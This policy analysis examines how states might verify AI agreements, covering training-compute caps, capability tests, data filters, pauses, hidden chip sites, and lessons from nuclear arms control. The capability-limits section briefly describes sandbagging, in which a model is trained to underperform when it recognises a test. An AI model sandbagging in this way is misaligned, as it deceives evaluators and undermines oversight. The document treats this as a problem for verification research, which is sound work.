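Harack and colleagues assessed whether several families of agreement could be verified in July 2025, and whether they could be after five years of serious effort. They considered agreements to pool resources already verifiable, along with agreements to share knowledge or chips, provided the sender could tolerate the risk of misuse. They judged rules on what data centres compute unverifiable at the time but verifiable after five years. For joint detection of AI emergencies, their five-year answer was "maybe".

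They deliberately made pessimistic assumptions, such as that a developer could spread a training run over many small data centres with little loss of efficiency, and that a treaty might have to cover the secret work of armies and intelligence agencies. In their main scheme, state A's data centre issues commitments to everything it computes. State A later takes the underlying data to a neutral data centre that both states have inspected, where software runs state B's secret tests and releases only the results. The commitments could come from security features in existing chips or from new devices on the network. They thought that developing and installing devices outside the chips might take as little as several months of focused work, but that many questions remained about the cost and scale of the network version.

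*Verifying International Agreements on AI*, also from July 2025, describes six largely independent layers of verification. Three are technical: security features built into chips, network taps, and sensors such as power meters. The other three rely on people, and are whistleblower programmes, interviews with staff, and national intelligence. Baker and co-authors argue that a full version of any one layer could verify compliance by itself, but they expect that states could get around the technical layers until research has made substantial progress.

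The two reports disagree most clearly about evidence from staff. Harack and colleagues consider it too unreliable, and too great a security risk, for an agreement to depend on it alone. Baker and colleagues rely on it for half of their layers, though they acknowledge that a whistleblower programme's success depends on how many people know about a violation and how loyal they are.

A secret project is more likely to be reported if more people work on it. If it employs 500 people, and each independently has a 0.5% chance of reporting it in a given year, there is a 92% chance that at least one of them will. With 50 people, the chance is only 22%. Threats against informants would lower it further, and so would replacing some of the staff with AI agents.

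Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025), at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, propose a much stricter agreement, in which a coalition led by the United States and China would halt dangerous advances in AI but keep today's safe applications available. The agreement would cap the number of operations used in training, and verify the cap by tracking chips and checking their use. They think this would work technically if states adopted it now, although advances in AI could weaken it.

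This is more optimistic than Harack and colleagues' view of data-centre rules, partly because the rule is simpler. Inspectors enforcing a halt need to know where the chips are and roughly what they are doing, but not what each model can do. The two states would need less new technology if they allowed more physical access, though A would then reveal more. The proposal's limits on dangerous research would be harder to check, because a small group can work on a new training method with few chips.

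The most recent of the four reports, Shih, Song and colleagues (2026), *US-China Verification of Frontier AI*, has Chinese, American and other authors. They first turn a governance goal into a concrete, checkable claim, then discuss three complementary ways to check it, based on oversight, proofs and infrastructure. They think the available mechanisms vary in maturity, and that finding arrangements both countries would accept will take more research, more testing, and talks with governments and industry.

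### Six rules and what they require

The table shows six rules that States A and B might adopt. The "In principle" column assumes that the cryptography is sound and ignores cost.

| Rule | Kind of claim | In principle | Practice in late 2026 | What B must still trust |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A releases only tested models | Identity | A can prove it for any answer in its log | Prototypes can prove samples of answers from very large models | The log covers every use, and the tools are the ones B tested |
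| A dangerous ability stays below a set level | Behaviour, on an agreed test | A can prove a score, but not that the ability is absent | Outside evaluators have run secret tests on trusted hardware in trials | The test brings out everything the model can do |
| Training stays under a computation cap | Training, plus absence | A can prove it for a run it declares | Designs, but no proof of a complete large run | A did no further training elsewhere |
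| Training excludes certain data | Training | A can prove that it applied an agreed filter | Designs, but no proof of a complete large run | The filter catches what matters, including in text that other models wrote |
| A pauses large training runs | Absence, for a period | B can check known chips, but not unknown ones | Inspectors can confirm a shutdown; separating training from other work is still hard | The count of A's chips |
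| A has no secret facilities | Absence | No exchange of messages can prove it | Satellite images, intelligence and sales records | B's own intelligence and the chip makers' records |

### Rules about released models

The rule that A may release only tested models comes closest to what a proof can establish. A commits to the weights that B tested and later uses a system like FlashProve to prove that a random sample of its answers came from those weights.

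The difficulty is deciding what counts as the same model. After the test, A could connect the model to the internet, let it run programs, give it more time to reason or have many copies work together. The weights would still match the commitment, but the system might be able to do much more. Harack and colleagues warn that their scheme can't by itself verify computations that use outside tools such as the internet, because a model can send and receive data through them.

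A and B could define the tested system to include its tools, its hidden instructions and a limit on its reasoning time, and require a new test whenever any of these changed. They would also have to define "release", because B may worry most about a model that A uses only in its own laboratories, for instance to design weapons.

A limit on a dangerous ability sounds more direct. To state it exactly, write M for the model and S for the set of ways in which someone might use it, including different prompts, tools and rounds of extra training. The model's ability is then

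ability(M) = max score(M, s), for s in S.

Each test measures the model's score when it is used in one particular way, so it gives a lower bound on the model's ability. Suppose the limit is 40% on a test of virology skills. If the model scores 25% with plain questions and 35% with a search tool, B knows that the model's ability is at least 35%. After a little more training on virology papers, the same model might score 55%. A single score above the limit proves a violation, but scores below it don't prove compliance, because a method B hasn't tried might produce a higher one.

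The states can make the rule verifiable by listing the methods in S. A would then have to prove a fixed number of scores, which it could do with zero-knowledge proofs or trusted hardware.

An owner might also train a model to do badly when it recognises a test, which researchers call sandbagging. The score would then be misleading even if every proof were valid. Harack and colleagues list sandbagging among the open problems of model evaluation. B could ask to retrain a copy inside a protected computer to see whether hidden abilities emerge, but the result would depend on how well B's experts chose the training.

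### Rules about training

Many proposals start with a cap on training computation. An article in War on the Rocks calls monitoring computing resources the most straightforward limit, because data centres and their power supplies are visible and an agreement could require their owners to hand over usage logs. Chips could later add cryptographic evidence about the computations they run.

For a declared run, the design by Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues would let A prove a running total of operations without revealing the model. But the total has to include every earlier run the model was built on. If A trains a model with 4 × 10²⁵ operations and then continues training it in two more runs of the same size, each run is well below the cap of 10²⁶, but the final model took 1.2 × 10²⁶ operations to train. A would therefore have to link each run to the commitment from the previous one, back to the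 random starting weights.

Even a perfect chain covers only the training that A declares, so the training claim depends on the absence claim.

A rule about excluded data might forbid training on detailed research about dangerous viruses. A could commit to its training data, then prove that an agreed filter checked every document and that training used only those that passed. This would take far less work than proving something about all the model's possible answers, because the filter reads each document once.

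Random inspection would work poorly here. Suppose the data consist of 10 billion documents, of which 1,000 are forbidden papers. By the rule of three, B would have to read about 30 million random documents for a 95% chance of finding at least one. Running a filter over every document is better, but the filter has to detect the papers. A list of hashes catches only exact copies. A network that identifies the subject would also catch paraphrases, though it would make some mistakes.

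The rule also restricts only the training data, so the model might still derive a forbidden method from ordinary textbooks or retrieve it after release. If another model trained on the papers had written some of the training data, that data could contain the knowledge in harmless-looking pieces. B would have to assume that the filter only makes a dangerous ability less likely, and test for the ability separately.

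### Pauses and secret facilities

A complete shutdown of known data centres would be fairly easy to check. Inspectors could seal the buildings or watch the power meters, and no legitimate work would be running that could hide training. But states would probably want to keep hospitals, companies and government offices supplied with AI during a pause, so the chips would keep running.

Inspectors would then have to distinguish training from other uses. This is hardest for reinforcement learning, in which a model produces many answers and learns from the ones that score well. Much of that work is generating text, which an ordinary service also does. Inspectors could detect the difference by tapping the network and rerunning samples of the work, but the full systems for this exist only as designs. For now, B would do better to negotiate a lower limit on the number of active chips than to rely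 on distinguishing between uses.

A longer pause also requires a more accurate count of chips. A run of 10²⁶ operations takes about 2.9 million H100-days, so around 16,000 hidden H100s could finish it during a six-month pause, and about 8,000 could finish it during a year-long pause.

The rule against secret facilities depends on the absence claim itself, that A has no facilities it hasn't declared. B can't verify this through any protocol with the machines A declares, so it has to rely on outside evidence. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* treats this as a separate goal, which includes finding large collections of chips that a state has spread across many sites.

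If Harack and colleagues' pessimistic assumption about scattered training is correct, the training sites could be very hard to find. A hundred sites with 290 H100s each could complete the same run in about 100 days. The chips at each site would draw only about 200 kilowatts, compared with 20 megawatts for a single large site. Satellite images would help much less than records of who bought the chips. Those records are most useful if the states start keeping them before an agreement, because nobody can reconstruct past sales with certainty.

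### When a provable rule misses its aim

B wants to avoid facing a dangerous model, and it uses training computation as a stand-in for danger because computation is easier to count. Baker and his co-authors warn that proving compliance with a technical rule doesn't prove that the rule achieves its purpose. Someone has to show separately that models below the cap are safe enough.

The United States and the Soviet Union faced this problem in 1972. Their first agreement on strategic weapons limited missile launchers, which satellites could count, but not the number of warheads on each missile. Both countries then put several warheads on many of their missiles, which let them add thousands of warheads without exceeding the launcher limit.

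For AI, better training methods could have a similar effect. Suppose the computation needed for a given ability halves every year. After three years, a developer under a cap of 10²⁶ operations could build a model that would have taken 8 × 10²⁶ when the agreement began. To keep the same limit on ability, the states would have to lower the cap each year, reaching 1.25 × 10²⁵ after three years. A run of that size would need about 3,600 H100s for 100 days instead of 29,000, so it would be easier to hide.

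A model can also gain ability after training, by reasoning for longer, using better tools or receiving a short round of fine-tuning that barely changes the total. And a cap could block a large model that poses no danger, such as one that forecasts the weather.

The closer a rule is to the real aim, the harder it usually is to prove compliance. B can count chips directly, but chips can be used for almost anything. The number of operations in a declared run, which A can prove, is a slightly better indicator of danger, and the model's score on a virology test is better still. B would most like to check that nobody could use the model to build a biological weapon, but there is no agreed formula for that claim.

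Treaty writers can get around part of this problem by combining rules. They could use the cap to decide which models need testing, and the test to decide which ones A may release. A dangerous model would then escape testing only if it was trained below the cap and was more capable than expected. The states could lower the cap whenever they found through testing that models just above it had become dangerous.

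### How certain B needs to be

Baker and his co-authors want verification to work even against a state determined to conceal a violation. Brundage and colleagues' top level of assurance sets a similar standard for audits. State A controls its own territory, has an intelligence service and can spend years looking for the weakest point in an inspection system, so a method that stops only careless violators could give B false confidence.

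Iraq, for example, accepted inspections by the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), which checks that countries don't divert civilian nuclear material to weapons. Inspectors regularly visited its declared facilities, but they discovered its large secret weapons programme only after the 1991 Gulf War. Part of the programme was at a site they had been visiting. The agency had checked the material Iraq declared and had few powers to look for anything else. In 1997 it introduced a new kind of agreement that gives inspectors wider access.

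The possible reward for cheating on an AI agreement strengthens this argument, because a 90% chance of detection would not reassure a government that expected undetected cheating to be fatal.

Arms control specialists often apply a more modest standard. In 1988, the US negotiator Paul Nitze described effective verification as the ability to detect a militarily significant violation early enough to respond and deny the violator its benefit. *Trust, but P(verify)*, an essay by Panda and James McKeon (2026), similarly describes the IAEA's task as the timely detection of the diversion of significant quantities of material.

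The agency defines a significant quantity of plutonium as 8 kilograms, and its inspectors aim to detect the diversion of freshly separated plutonium within about a month. For B, the counterpart of 8 kilograms might be 2.9 million H100-days. An agreement on AI would have to revise its quantity regularly, because the computation needed for a dangerous model may fall quickly, while the plutonium needed for a bomb changes little over the years.

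Panda argues that good verification means avoiding worst-case thinking. Uncertainty about an adversary's capabilities can encourage harmful reactions, and B would be more uncertain without an agreement. A treaty that leaves a 10% chance of missing a hidden project may be much better for B than an open race in which A needs no secrecy. A government that insists on certainty will never sign such a treaty, because it can't be certain that no hidden project exists.

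The harm from a missed violation depends partly on where the states set their limits. Suppose models become dangerous at 10²⁷ operations and the cap is 10²⁶. B can tolerate missing a run slightly over the cap, because to reach the dangerous level within 100 days, A would need about 290,000 H100s drawing 200 megawatts, and B would be much more likely to find those. But if the computation needed for a given ability halves each year, this tenfold margin disappears in about three years and four months.

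Combining several imperfect methods can also make detection more likely. If six independent layers each have a 50% chance of detecting a violation, together they have a 98% chance. But the layers may not be independent. If A can defeat all three technical layers with one trick and silence all the human sources with one threat, the chance is only 75%. More layers also cause more false alarms. If six independent layers each give a false alarm in 5% of inspections, about 26% of inspections will have at least one.

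The two standards are compatible if they apply to different things. Engineers should test each tool against a state determined to cheat, because a power meter that A can easily fool provides no evidence under any standard. Governments should judge the whole agreement by whether B would discover a serious violation in time. Timely discovery seems achievable for a cap with a wide margin, given enough access and an accurate chip count, but it is much harder for a rule that a single copied file could break.

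### Inspectors and embedded evaluators

The IAEA checks whether a country's civilian nuclear programme is really civilian. Panda emphasises that this is different from verifying arms control, which happens between states that have agreed to limit their weapons. People who call for an "IAEA for AI" often overlook this distinction. Arms control verification methods also vary with the agreement. The 1987 treaty on intermediate-range missiles allowed very intrusive inspections, while the monitoring network for the nuclear test ban works entirely at a distance.

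The non-proliferation treaty requires comprehensive IAEA inspections only in countries without nuclear weapons. The United States and the Soviet Union never relied on the agency to count each other's warheads. An AI agency modelled on the IAEA could check ordinary data centres around the world, but an agreement between the two leading AI powers would look more like US-Soviet arms control.

*Nuclear Arms Control Verification and Lessons for AI Treaties* (Baker, 2023) reviews three types of agreement and concludes that, with enough preparation, the foreseeable problems of verifying AI development would be no worse than those nuclear inspectors have managed. *Trust but Quantify* (Wan, Miars and colleagues, 2026) warns that verification tools differ greatly in strength, so a treaty's list of inspection methods can look impressive without giving inspectors much access.

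Some AI companies now give outsiders unusually deep access. On 15 October 2026, Anthropic announced in *An update on independent evaluators* that it had given six staff of METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models, access similar to an employee's. Anthropic compared them to resident bank examiners. It can't veto their reports, but it can require narrow redactions. In November, OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* announced agreements with METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire. Each group works within an agreed scope and publishes independently, but OpenAI can redact confidential information and ask for delays.

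Embedded evaluators can find things that no proof about a committed model would show. They can ask an engineer why a test result looks odd, compare computing budgets with declared projects, or notice that staff keep mentioning a model that isn't on the list. They can also judge whether an answer is harmful without first turning the question into a formula. For the training and absence claims, this evidence may be better than anything B could get through an interface.

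It also depends on the company's cooperation. A few outsiders can't follow everything at a large developer and may never hear about a project that a small group keeps separate. Within one country, though, an evaluator can threaten to resign publicly, a court can enforce a contract, and journalists can ask why a report is late.

State B's inspectors would have none of these protections in State A, and A would see them as a serious security risk. Guards can stop an inspector from carrying away a 200-gigabyte file of weights, but they can't stop the inspector from remembering how A trains its models, and a few sentences about that might save B months of work. An experienced inspector would have to understand such ideas to do the job, and might return to B's own AI programme afterwards. A would also worry that the inspectors would recruit informants.

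Inspectors from a neutral country would reduce these risks, but few countries have enough experts, and many of those experts have worked for companies in one of the leading states. China would also have little reason to treat an American nonprofit like METR as neutral, even if it was entirely independent of the US government.

The missile treaty suggests an easier place to put inspectors. *If you can't trust then verify* recounts how American inspectors spent two decades outside a Russian missile factory, X-raying every container big enough to hold a banned missile. Russian inspectors did the same in Utah. Both teams checked products as they left the factory, so they didn't need to learn how the missiles were made. For AI, the equivalent would be staff who guard network taps, check seals on servers and count chips as they enter or leave a data centre. A might let them in because they would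 learn much less than an embedded evaluator.

Panda considers politics a bigger obstacle to nuclear verification than technology, and recommends preparing the technical work even when an agreement seems unlikely. He and McKeon propose an exchange between verification experts. In 1988, American and Soviet scientists each measured a nuclear explosion at the other country's test site to compare their methods. Two treaties limiting underground explosions, signed by the two countries in the 1970s, came into force in 1990. American and Chinese experts could begin with an open-weight model and an ordinary server, which would expose neither side's secrets, and test whether each could catch the other breaking an agreed rule.
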